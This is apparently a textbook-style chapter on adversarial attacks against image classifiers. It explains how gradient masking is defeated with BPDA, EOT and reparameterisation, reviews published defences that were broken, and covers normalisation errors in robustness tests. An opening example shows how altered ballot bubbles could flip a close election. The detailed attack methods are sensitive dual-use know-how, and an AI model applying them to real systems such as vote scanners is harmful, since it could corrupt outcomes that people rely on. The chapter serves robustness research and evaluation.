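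Even a low success rate could matter in a close election. In an example from Mahmood and colleagues, the leading candidate is two points ahead, 12% of voters leave the contest blank, and every ballot carries an altered bubble for the trailing candidate. The scanner misreads 10% of those bubbles as filled. If the ballot was for the leader, it now appears to have votes for both candidates, so the scanner returns it. 30% of those voters submit it anyway and lose their vote. The vote shares in the published example do not add up to 100%, but the conclusion holds with shares that do. If the leader starts with 45% and the other candidate with 43%, the misread blank ballots add 1.2 points to the second candidate's total and the spoiled ones take 1.35 points from the leader's. The leader then loses by 43.65% to 44.2%.

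## How masked gradients are overcome: the defences that failed

Mahmood and colleagues overcame the zero gradients of their ballot classifiers by changing the loss. Other causes of masking need other remedies, which some defenders doubted attackers would find. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues argued that a strong defence of this kind should be random and non-differentiable. They criticised adversarial training because an attacker can compute the trained network's gradients. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues found ways around both properties and reduced the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' strongest defence to 0%.

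### Steps without a derivative

Suppose a defence applies a transformation g to the image x and passes the result to a classifier f. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole system is a product:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇f(g(x))

J(x) lists the slope of every output of g with respect to every input, and ∇f(g(x)) is the classifier's own gradient at the transformed image. If g rounds the pixel values, every slope in J is zero, so their product is zero even though ∇f(g(x)) is still usable.

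Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps the classifier's gradient and replaces J. A defender wants the transformation to remove noise but otherwise preserve the picture, so g(x) is close to x. The function that returns x unchanged, the identity, has a slope of 1 for each value. Using its slopes in place of J gives

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(g(x))

The attacker therefore transforms the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed image, and uses that gradient to change the original.

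A slope of 1 is a reasonable substitute for a slope of zero because, as an input rises from 0 to 1, its rounded value also rises from 0 to 1, so the average slope is 1. In the earlier example with eight brightness levels, a value of 0.34 rounds down until it passes 0.357. With BPDA and steps of 2/255, the attack keeps raising the value even though the first two steps don't change the rounded result, and the third step takes it past the threshold.

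The approximation can be a function other than the identity. Thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 at its own threshold. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with gradual ramps, but only when computing gradients. At a budget of 0.031, their attack reduced accuracy to 0%, whereas Buckman and colleagues' own attack had left it at 50%.

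BPDA usually needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each gradient is slightly wrong. It also has to run the real defence in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack became many times weaker against thermometer encoding and failed completely against another defence.

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) shows the importance of including the defence in the attack's forward pass. The paper tests a ResNet-50 with JPEG compression applied to its ImageNet inputs, using 10 steps of PGD at 4/255. Accuracy was 70.3% without an attack and 65.7% when the attacker ignored the compression. BPDA, which applied the compression in the forward pass and treated it as the identity in the backward pass, reduced accuracy to 18.7%. A separate network trained to imitate JPEG gave better gradients and reduced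 accuracy to 5.2%.

### Random defences

If a defence applies a random transformation t, the attacker can raise the average loss over all transformations. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y)]

The attacker estimates the right-hand side from a sample, using expectation over transformation (EOT), the method that also makes patches work in many scenes. EOT succeeds because a useful defence has to give the correct label under nearly every random draw. The classifier's average behaviour must therefore be stable, and the attacker can target that average.

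Xie and colleagues tried to make this average infeasible to compute. Their defence enlarges a 299 by 299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. Under their strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of these combinations, accuracy was 32.8% on images that Inception v3 had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible.

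But EOT needs only a random sample of the combinations. Athalye and colleagues drew new ones at each step and reduced accuracy to 0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all 10 runs.

Dhillon and colleagues set some of the network's internal values to zero at random, but tested this defence only against an attack that takes a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step and fixed a numerical fault that made the gradients explode. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

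### Defences that run a long computation

Some defences run a long search or generation process g on each image before passing it to the classifier f, and gradients vanish or explode when backpropagated through g. An attacker can avoid differentiating g by considering only images that g leaves unchanged. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where z is a new variable and h is a smooth function chosen so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The system's output is then f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), so the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to z through f and h alone.

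Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, shows how to find such a function. The defender trains a generator G that turns a list of numbers, z, into an image of a handwritten digit. For each image, the defence searches for the z whose G(z) is closest to it, then classifies G(z). In the team's own test, an attack that could change the image without limit fooled the strongest version of the defence less than 5% of the time, which is a warning sign of masking.

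Athalye and colleagues searched directly over z for a G(z) that was close to the original digit but that the classifier mislabelled. Such an image is already an output of the generator, so the defence's search, if perfect, would return it unchanged. The researchers found one for every digit, and the average change was about 1.5 times as large as the change needed to fool an undefended network.

These images did not fool the real system, because its search is imperfect and returns a slightly different image. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real system with BPDA and succeeded on 45% of the digits. The remaining 55% accuracy therefore depends on errors in the search, and improving the search might make the system easier to attack.

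If none of these remedies produces a useful gradient, the attacker can still transfer adversarial images from a similar network that lacks the masking step, or use a query attack such as Square Attack.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested these techniques on defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. They chose the nine papers that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without proving it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six as completely broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly broken. The table gives the accuracy they measured for each defence.

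| First author and method | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy left | Combined with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckman, thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 0% | 30% |
| Ma, detector based on distances between images | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 5% | – |
| Guo, input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005, scaled L2 | 0% | Proposed, no figure given |
| Dhillon, random removal of internal values | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 0% | – |
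| Xie, random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031, L-infinity | 0% | – |
| Song, PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 9% | No better than adversarial training alone |
| Samangouei, Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005, scaled L2 | 55% (0% in theory) | – |
| Mądry, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 47% | – |
| Na, a cheaper form of adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015, L-infinity | 15% | – |

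The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and their published claims held up. However, Na and colleagues had claimed little robustness. At the same perturbation budget they used, 0.015, Mądry and colleagues' network kept an accuracy of more than 70%.

Adding a masking defence to adversarial training can reduce robustness. Buckman and colleagues reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack for thermometer encoding with adversarial training, but BPDA reduced it to 30%, below the 47% of adversarial training alone. The network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist the stronger one. Earlier evidence had suggested a problem, because images transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%, lower than under the white-box attack.

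Ma and colleagues' detector measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of its neighbours. They had not proposed it as a defence, so its failure reflects less on their judgement. Following the detector's gradient did not help the attacker, because the set of nearest neighbours keeps changing as the image does. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

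### Guo and colleagues' transformations

Guo and colleagues tested five ways of transforming an image before classification.

- **Cropping:** average the predictions for 30 random crops, each enlarged to full size.
- **Rounding:** reduce each pixel value to 3 bits, or eight levels.
- **JPEG:** compress the image at quality 75 out of 100.
- **Total variation minimisation:** discard about half of the pixel values at random and reconstruct the smoothest image that fits the rest.
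- **Quilting:** rebuild the image from pieces of 5 by 5 pixels, taken from a library of a million pieces of clean photographs. In some tests, the defence chose at random among the ten most similar pieces.

They used a ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 76%. When they added the transformations without retraining the network, cropping kept accuracy under attack at 40% to 60%, and total variation minimisation and quilting kept it at 30% to 40%. They then retrained the network on transformed images but still computed the attacks on the original network, and quilting stopped 80% to 90% of the attacks. When the attacker had access to the retrained network but not to the transformation, the better defences classified up to half of the attacked images correctly.

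None of these attackers knew about the transformation. Guo and colleagues wanted a defence that would work against an attacker who did, but they left the design of such attacks to future work. They also compared their results with those of a network trained on FGSM images, which classified only 5% of images correctly under an iterative attack. Cropping scored much higher, at 44%, but training on one-step attacks such as FGSM is a weak baseline.

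Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping, BPDA with the identity against rounding and JPEG compression, and both together against total variation minimisation and quilting. These attacks reduced accuracy to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered, where the strongest defences had kept more than 60%. They also made the classifier assign each image a target label chosen at random.

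That budget allows a change whose L2 norm is 1% of the image's L2 norm. Athalye and colleagues give the budget as 0.005 per pixel value in their table and 0.05 in their text. The smaller figure fits better, since 1% of a typical pixel value of 0.5 is 0.005.

### Two patch defences

Patch defences have failed in the same way. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) re-tested two that try to find and remove the patch.

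Digital Watermarking, which Hayes proposed in 2018, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It then blanks out a dense region of large values, which often marks the patch. Hayes reported 63% accuracy against patches of 42 by 42 pixels on 400 ImageNet images, and a drop of 12 percentage points in accuracy on clean images.

Local Gradient Smoothing, by Naseer and colleagues, uses a different kind of gradient, the difference between neighbouring pixels. Patches tend to contain abrupt changes, so the defence darkens pixels where the image changes sharply:

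x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − λ · g(x))

Here g(x) is the local rate of change, rescaled and thresholded, and λ sets the strength. If λ is 1, a pixel value of 0.8 drops to 0.08 where g is 0.9, but only to 0.72 where g is 0.1.

Chiang and colleagues first attacked each system with an iterative version of FGSM that ignored the defence, and got results close to the published ones. They then included the defence in the attack. The table shows the remaining accuracy for three patch sizes, measured in pixels, using VGG-19 for Digital Watermarking and Inception v3 for Local Gradient Smoothing.

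| Defence | Attacker includes the defence | 42 × 42 | 52 × 52 | 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watermarking | No | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital Watermarking | Yes | 13% | 8% | 5% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | No | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | Yes | 14% | 5% | 3% |

Chiang and colleagues broke Digital Watermarking with BPDA, treating the blanking step as the identity when computing gradients. Naseer and colleagues had already claimed that Local Gradient Smoothing resisted BPDA. Chiang and colleagues attacked that defence by differentiating the multiplication in its formula instead. The threshold has no useful derivative, but the multiplication's derivative was enough for the attack. The attacker can presumably find patterns with gentler transitions, which the defence hardly darkens.

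The attacker in these tests could place patches only in the corners of the image, so accuracy would probably be even lower if patches could go anywhere. In response, Chiang and colleagues built the first certified defence against patches. It allows every pixel in a possible patch to take any value from 0 to 1 and calculates how much the class scores could change.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

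The defence with the spiky loss surface from the previous section is a more recent case. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, under AutoAttack at 8/255 and without adversarial training. At the time, this matched the leading networks on CIFAR-10 and beat them on CIFAR-100.

The network receives noisy copies of the image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, enlarged to the original size, with random changes of position, contrast and colour. The system uses class scores from several internal layers because an attack that fools the last layer often affects earlier layers less.

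A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores. Suppose three layers score an image of a dog as follows, and the attacker has completely fooled layer C.

| | Dog | Cat | Dog, after subtracting the layer's highest score | Cat, after subtracting the layer's highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Layer B | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Layer C | 1 | 50 | −49 | 0 |

A plain average would give "cat" 18.7 and "dog" 3.3. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, as in the last two columns. It then subtracts each class's highest value across the layers, which is zero for both here. Finally, it takes a middle-ranking value for each class, here the second highest. "Dog" gets 0 and "cat" gets −1, so CrossMax correctly outputs "dog".

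CrossMax stops one layer from deciding the result, but it also hides most of the network from the attacker. The final score for "cat" comes from layer B alone, so small changes in layers A and C don't affect the output and contribute nothing to the gradient. A somewhat larger change can make a different layer the second highest, which abruptly changes the gradient.

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its inventors' public code, which produces somewhat weaker models than the largest ones in the original paper. They attacked 100 test images from each dataset, repeated each attack ten times because of the randomness, and strengthened the attacks in stages.

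| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging, more steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per image, including a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

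Plain PGD was already stronger than AutoAttack, probably because its many steps partly averaged out the randomness. The next stage replaced CrossMax with a simple average of the layers' scores, which made the network much easier to attack. The images made on this modified network also fooled the original, which showed that CrossMax had been hiding existing adversarial examples. The easier attack alone would not have shown this, because removing CrossMax could also have removed real robustness.

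On CIFAR-10, transfer lowered accuracy by 21 points and the last set of improvements lowered it by 16. Averaging probably contributed more than its apparent 5 points, because the last set of improvements also increased the number of averaged gradients, to as many as 100. The second attack used APGD with the same transfer and averaging. It started with three times the permitted perturbation limit and reduced this to 8/255 for the last 40% of the steps. On its own, this attack reduced accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100.

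These results are corrected. The first version of the evaluation, from November 2024, reported nearly zero robust accuracy because of a programming error. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes the error. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image. Fort found changes of about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four. After 20 rounds, the total change could reach 160/255, enough to overwhelm the image.

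Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error and rewrote the attack. It now saves the altered images to disk, and a separate program tests them against the original images and the defence.

Fort maintains that the defence is meaningfully robust. In a preliminary test with the correct budget, a stronger version that used 54 layers kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. His figure and the 13.6% come from different models, so they do not contradict each other. Both are upper estimates and less than half the original 48%.

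He also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the defence, because the altered images fool people too. He showed a lecture audience two of them with a short list of possible classes, and the audience mostly agreed with the network that a house was a road and the sea a mountain. Bartoldson and colleagues found similar cases on CIFAR-10, so the effect is probably real. But two images he chose can't establish how common it is, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful changes resembled the new class.

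### Purification by compression and diffusion

The strongest argument for transforming the image comes from purification, in which a trained model reconstructs a clean version for the classifier. Räber and colleagues tested neural networks that compress and decompress images. Some are designed only to keep the output close to the original. Others are also designed to make it look realistic, so they add plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where compression has removed it.

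The apparent robustness of Hyperprior, a compressor without this realism, came entirely from gradient masking. Under 10 steps of PGD at 4/255, accuracy was 78.8% when the attacker used the compressor's own gradients, but 1.0% when the attacker used BPDA and an imitation network. Replacing the compressor's gradients with random numbers made almost no difference to the first attack, so those gradients had contained no useful information.

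CRDR, a compressor with an adjustable level of realism, did better. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images under PGD at 4/255, with gradients computed through the compressor.

| Attack steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 7.7% | 19.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

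The figures level off after about 200 steps, which suggests that some of the robustness is real. Realism also improves robustness beyond its effect on clean accuracy. After 400 steps, the high-realism version keeps 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 17% for the low-realism version.

Räber and colleagues conclude that masking does not explain the benefit of realism. They found that both versions had similarly rough loss surfaces, and that BPDA was no stronger against CRDR at 4/255 than an attack using CRDR's own gradients. But both surfaces were about six times as variable as the plain classifier's, so some masking remains. The attacks on the classifier also used only cross-entropy, and a margin loss might lower the 19.2% further.

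Even if that figure holds, it is low given how much clean accuracy CRDR loses. The classifier's clean accuracy was about 79% with Hyperprior but only 62% with CRDR. An adversarially trained network in Räber and colleagues' comparison had a similar clean accuracy and kept 33.2% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. They also put CRDR in front of 11 leading models from RobustBench, and it lowered the robust accuracy of every one.

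Purifying an image with a diffusion model takes more computation. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic pictures by gradually removing the noise. The defence adds noise to the incoming image to obscure the attacker's changes, then uses the model to remove both. Nie and colleagues proposed this method, DiffPure, in 2022. Lee and Kim later found a stronger attack on it and proposed an improved version of the defence, which they tested with the same attack but not with one designed for their changes.

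In their tests on ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy was 38.7% for DiffPure and 42.2% for the improved version. In a small test at 8/255, Räber and colleagues reduced the improved version's accuracy to about 20%.

No one can be confident in these figures, because a thorough attack takes so much computation. The improved version needs more than an hour to process 100 images on one graphics card, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, lacked the memory to combine BPDA with averaging against DiffPure. With averaging alone, a ResNet kept 36.4% accuracy under PGD and 40.9% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD and should have lowered accuracy at least as much, so neither figure is likely to be close to the true one. Athalye and colleagues point out that making an attack slower does not make a defence more robust.

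Guesmi and Shafique propose a much faster defence, also called DRIFT, in which an image passes through one of four small filters chosen at random. They train the filters to have gradients that point in different directions, which makes averaging them less useful to an attacker. In their own adaptive tests on ImageNet at 4/255, four classifiers kept 48% to 64% accuracy with DRIFT, while accuracy with JPEG compression fell to 0%.

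There are two reasons to expect a stronger attack to lower those figures. First, the training terms that separate the gradients raised the ResNet's accuracy under adaptive PGD from 3.7% to 53.8%, and those terms act on the same gradients that the attack uses. Second, Guesmi and Shafique's theorem covers noise computed for one filter and used against another, but an attacker who averages gradients is working against all four filters. If the four gradients have equal length and are at right angles to each other, a small step along their average still raises each filter's loss half as much as a step of the same L2 length along that filter's own gradient.

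### Attackers who cannot adapt

Masking and purification can work well against an attacker who does not know about the defence. Räber and colleagues computed noise at 4/255 on the unprotected ResNet-50 and then added the defence. With high-realism CRDR, accuracy dropped only from 61.7% to 59.8%. Guo and colleagues' best combination of transformations kept accuracy at about 71% under similar conditions.

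It is hard to predict how well a defence will protect against attackers who are unaware of it, because the result depends on the model and the attack, and the defender can't choose the attack. In Guesmi and Shafique's tests, attackers who were unaware of JPEG compression at quality 75 used PGD to reduce Inception v3's accuracy from 78.3% to 6.9%. A ResNet's accuracy was 35.5% under PGD and 15.3% under Square Attack, but a transformer's was 2.7% under PGD and 67.7% under Square Attack.

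The protection also depends on keeping the defence's transformations secret, which is difficult. JPEG compression and resizing are so common that a careful attacker may include them in an EOT average without knowing whether the target uses them. Fresh random numbers are harder to guess, but Xie and colleagues' defence used them and its accuracy still fell to 0%, because the attacker needed to know only the range of possible transformations.

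Masking alone gives no protection against query attacks, because they do not use gradients. Randomness does increase the number of queries they need. Suppose a trial change lowers the correct class's lead by 0.1, but a random transformation shifts the lead with a standard deviation of 0.5. Comparing one query before the change with one after will show the right direction only 56% of the time. Averaging 50 queries before and 50 after raises this to 84%, but takes fifty times as many queries.

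A service that allows each user only a few hundred queries could benefit from that. But much of the protection comes from the query limit, which works with any classifier, including an adversarially trained one. Neither randomness nor a query limit stops an attacker who computes the image on a substitute network and submits it once.

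## Normalising the input: what it can and cannot stop

Compression and purification try to remove the attacker's changes from an image. Normalisation is a simpler step that rescales the pixel values before they reach the classifier's first layer. Almost every classifier includes it, because it makes training easier. Whether it affects an attack depends mainly on where the rescaling constants come from.

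### Fixed constants and image statistics

Range scaling maps every pixel value to a standard interval. Dividing by 255 gives values from 0 to 1. Doubling the result and subtracting 1 gives values from −1 to 1.

Standardisation subtracts a fixed mean from each pixel value and divides the result by a fixed standard deviation. Engineers compute both from the training images, typically one pair for each colour. The usual ImageNet means are 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. A red value of 0.60 becomes (0.60 − 0.485)/0.229 = 0.50 in every image.

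Per-image normalisation uses each image's mean and standard deviation, so the same red value can become different numbers in two photographs. Contrast stretching and histogram equalisation also depend on the image. Stretching sets the darkest value to 0 and the lightest to 1. Equalisation replaces each value with the share of the image's pixels that are darker.

*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) lists several normalisation formulas used for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and argues that a black-box attacker cannot easily work out which one a system applies. However, such an attacker seldom needs to know the formula; in Square Attack, for example, the attacker submits ordinary images and the target system normalises them.

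### Why fixed normalisation is no defence

The first layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant. For one input x with weight w and constant b, standardisation followed by the first layer gives

w · (x − μ)/σ + b = (w/σ) · x + (b − wμ/σ)

The right-hand side is an ordinary first layer applied to the raw pixel, with a different weight and constant. If w is 0.5 and b is 0.1, the red channel's new weight is 2.18 and its new constant is −0.96. Both versions turn a red value of 0.60 into 0.35. (Many convolutional layers surround the image with zeros. The version without normalisation has to surround it with the mean colour instead.)

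For every network with fixed normalisation, there is therefore a network without it that gives each image the same label as the first network does, so the two have the same adversarial examples.

Fixed normalisation does not mask gradients. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a raw pixel is the gradient with respect to the normalised value, divided by σ. Since σ is positive, the gradient keeps its sign, so FGSM and PGD move each pixel in the same direction as before.

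Multiplying every input by a very small number shrinks the noise, but it shrinks the picture by the same factor. The network then has to learn larger weights to classify the picture, and those weights enlarge the noise again. Rounding to fewer brightness levels does discard information, but an attacker can get around that too, as the section on gradient masking showed.

### What it changes in training

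Normalising the inputs usually makes training converge faster, and it can also produce a different network. One reason is that the weight on the raw pixel is w/σ, as the formula above shows, so a plain gradient step with a given learning rate changes that weight by 1/σ² times as much as it would without normalisation. For σ = 0.229, the factor is 19. The first layer then learns at a different speed relative to the others, and training may end with different weights.

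Nothing in this arithmetic makes a network more likely to be robust. Other ways of preparing the training images can affect robustness, though, as Li, Cheng and colleagues found in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. In CIFAR-10, 300 of the 3,072 directions account for 96.85% of the variation. They removed the other directions from the training images, and in some runs added strong random noise along ten of those, so that the network could not rely on faint patterns there. They left the test images unchanged.

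The table shows their results for DenseNet, a convolutional network. The last column gives the average L2 norm of the smallest change their attack needed to fool the network.

| Training | Clean error | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.92% | 0.090 |
| 300 directions kept | 11.71% | 0.256 |
| 300 directions kept, noise added | 16.53% | 0.308 |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 21.22% | 0.664 |

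Preparing the training images made the network up to three times as hard to fool, but adversarial training made it more than seven times as hard. Li and colleagues also combined the 300-direction version with a different training loss and tested it with PGD at 8/255. Its accuracy fell from 43.9% after 10 attack steps to 29.2% after 50, while that of an ordinary adversarially trained network fell from 50.5% to 48.9%. The longer attack therefore widened the gap between the two methods from about 7 points to about 20.

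### A budget in the wrong units

The main danger of fixed normalisation is that it can spoil a robustness test. The L-infinity budget applies to raw pixel values, but many programs normalise images while loading them, so the attack code receives normalised values. The tester then has to divide the budget by σ. For the red channel, where σ is 0.229, a budget of 8/255 becomes 0.137.

A tester who forgets to convert 8/255 to normalised units changes the normalised values by 0.031. In pixel units, this is only 0.229 × 8/255, or about 1.8/255.

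| Normalisation | Correct budget after normalising | Pixel change if the tester applies 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Range from 0 to 1 | 0.031 | 8/255 |
| Range from −1 to 1 | 0.063 | 4/255 |
| ImageNet, red (σ = 0.229) | 0.137 | 1.83/255 |
| ImageNet, green (σ = 0.224) | 0.140 | 1.79/255 |
| ImageNet, blue (σ = 0.225) | 0.139 | 1.80/255 |

CIFAR-10's standard deviations are about 0.25, so the mistake turns an 8/255 test into one at about 2/255. Amini and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 49.12% at 8/255 and 77.72% at 2/255, so a tester who made this mistake would overstate its robust accuracy by almost 29 points.

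Testing on an undefended network may not reveal the mistake. In the same experiments, the ordinarily trained ResNet-18's accuracy had already dropped to 4.86% at 2/255, which looks like a successful attack. If a defender makes the same error in adversarial training, they train and test the network at the same small budget, and the results look consistent. An attacker who uses the full 8/255 will do much more damage.

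The step size and the limits on pixel values need the same conversion as the budget. In the red channel, for example, standardisation changes black from 0 to −2.12 and white from 1 to 2.25. A tester who clips normalised red values to the range from 0 to 1 forces every raw value into the range from 0.485 to 0.714. This ruins the picture and makes the attack look stronger than it is.

Leaving out the clipping altogether also favours the attacker, but probably not by much. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, let PGD move pixel values outside the range from black to white. The accuracy of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell only from 43.2% to 43.0%.

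*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), which tests classifiers on images made from financial data, shows the correct procedure. It sets the budget in raw pixel units, converts it if the network takes standardised inputs, and clips to the range from (0 − μ)/σ to (1 − μ)/σ.

An L2 budget is harder to convert because σ differs between colour channels. The permitted changes form a ball in pixel space but a slightly flattened ball after standardisation, so no single radius is exactly right. The simplest solution is to make normalisation the first layer of the network and attack the whole system from raw pixels. The software then computes the correct gradient, and the tester does not have to convert the budget.

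### When 0.02 means one brightness step

A published epsilon can mislead readers even if the attack itself ran correctly. UvA DL Notebooks' *Tutorial 10* standardises ImageNet images, then applies FGSM with an epsilon of 0.02. It correctly explains that this changes a pixel by about 1 on the 0–255 scale (0.02 × 0.229 × 255 = 1.17). The attack raised the error rate of a ResNet-34 from 19.10% to 93.56%.

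Sen, Sen and Chatterjee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models*, also use an epsilon of 0.02 and describe it as a change of about 1 out of 255. On the 0-to-1 scale, 0.02 is about 5 out of 255. Their description is correct only if they applied the attack after dividing the pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.22. They probably did, but they do not explain this.

The difference matters when readers compare results. At an epsilon of 0.02, Sen and colleagues measured an error rate of 87.10% for ResNet-101. A reader who assumes the usual units would think the attacker needed five brightness steps, when one was probably enough. The largest epsilon in their ImageNet tests, 0.10, would be about 6/255 instead of 26/255.

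### An optical-flow test with the wrong normalisation

Normalisation errors can also make a network look more vulnerable than it is. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) found such a case in earlier work by Ranjan and colleagues. An optical-flow network takes two successive video frames and estimates how far each pixel has moved. Ranjan and colleagues had shown that a patch in both frames could cause large errors, even far from it.

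During the attack, the networks FlowNetC and FlowNet2 received inputs scaled to the range from −1 to 1. In training, they had received values from 0 to 1 with the mean of each colour subtracted. The range from −1 to 1 is twice as wide, so the images in the attack had twice the contrast the networks had learned from.

Schrodi and colleagues repeated the measurements with the correct normalisation. The table shows the average distance, in pixels, between the estimated and true motion when each patch is placed where it does the most damage.

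| Network and normalisation | No patch | Patch 102 pixels wide | Patch 153 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC, −1 to 1 | 14.52 | 94.51 | 197.00 |
| FlowNetC, as in training | 11.50 | 52.66 | 51.99 |
| FlowNet2, −1 to 1 | 11.82 | 27.59 | 43.14 |
| FlowNet2, as in training | 10.07 | 12.40 | 13.36 |

The error without a patch changed by only 2 or 3 pixels, so someone who checked only clean performance could easily have missed the mismatch. But with the wrong normalisation, the larger patch appeared to add 31 pixels to FlowNet2's error, while with the right one it added only 3.

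The main finding about FlowNetC still held after the correction, because the smaller patch more than quadrupled the network's error. Most of FlowNet2's apparent vulnerability was an artefact of the test. This is consistent with the invertibility argument, which compares two systems that give the same labels, because changing the normalisation without changing the weights creates a different system.

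### What per-image normalisation cancels

Per-image normalisation does remove some changes completely. Take an image with d values, mean m and standard deviation s, and let zᵢ = (xᵢ − m)/s. Raising one pixel xⱼ affects every output, because it also changes m and s. The mean changes at a rate of 1/d. The standard deviation changes at a rate of zⱼ/d, since s² is the average of the squared distances from the mean. Combining these gives the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input:

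∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/s) · (δᵢⱼ − 1/d − zᵢzⱼ/d)

Here δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same pixel value and 0 otherwise. In matrix form, with **1** for a list of d ones, this is

J = (1/s) · (I − **11**ᵀ/d − zzᵀ/d)

Each of the two subtracted terms cancels changes in one direction. A change along **1** raises every value by the same amount, which makes the image brighter. A change along z moves every value away from the mean in proportion to its distance, which raises the contrast. These directions are perpendicular because the normalised values sum to zero. J multiplies any change perpendicular to both by 1/s, as fixed normalisation would with σ = s.

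For example, an image with four pixels, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, has normalised values of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Adding 0.1 to every pixel leaves these values unchanged, and so does moving every pixel halfway towards the mean. But if an attacker raises the first and last pixels by 0.1 and lowers the middle two by 0.1, the normalised values become −0.82, −0.82, 0 and 1.63.

In a 224 by 224 colour image, per-image normalisation therefore cancels only 2 of 150,528 directions, or 6 if the system normalises each colour separately. Random noise has on average about 0.001% of its squared L2 norm in the two cancelled directions. An attacker who computes noise by differentiating through the normalisation has little reason to use them, because the gradient has no component in either.

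The factor 1/s also does not separate noise from picture, because it scales both equally. In a foggy photograph with a standard deviation of 0.05, noise of 8/255 becomes 0.63 after normalisation, compared with 0.16 in a photograph with a standard deviation of 0.2. In both photographs, the noise is as large relative to the picture as it was before.

Cancelling brightness and contrast helps against changes in lighting. Instance normalisation applies a similar step to each image's activations inside the network. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020) reports that instance normalisation made a VGG-16 network unusually robust to altered contrast but more vulnerable to adversarial noise.

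### Stretching and equalising the histogram

Contrast stretching depends only on the darkest and lightest values in an image. If the values range from 0.3 to 0.7, stretching multiplies all differences by 2.5. An attacker can make the range 0 to 1 by inserting one black and one white pixel. Stretching then does nothing, and the rest of the picture has 60% less contrast than it would have had without them.

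Histogram equalisation increases differences in brightness most where many pixels have similar values. In a dull image with values spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, it stretches that interval to the full range from 0 to 1, so a change of 8/255 in one pixel becomes a change of about 40/255. The differences between the original pixels grow by the same factor.

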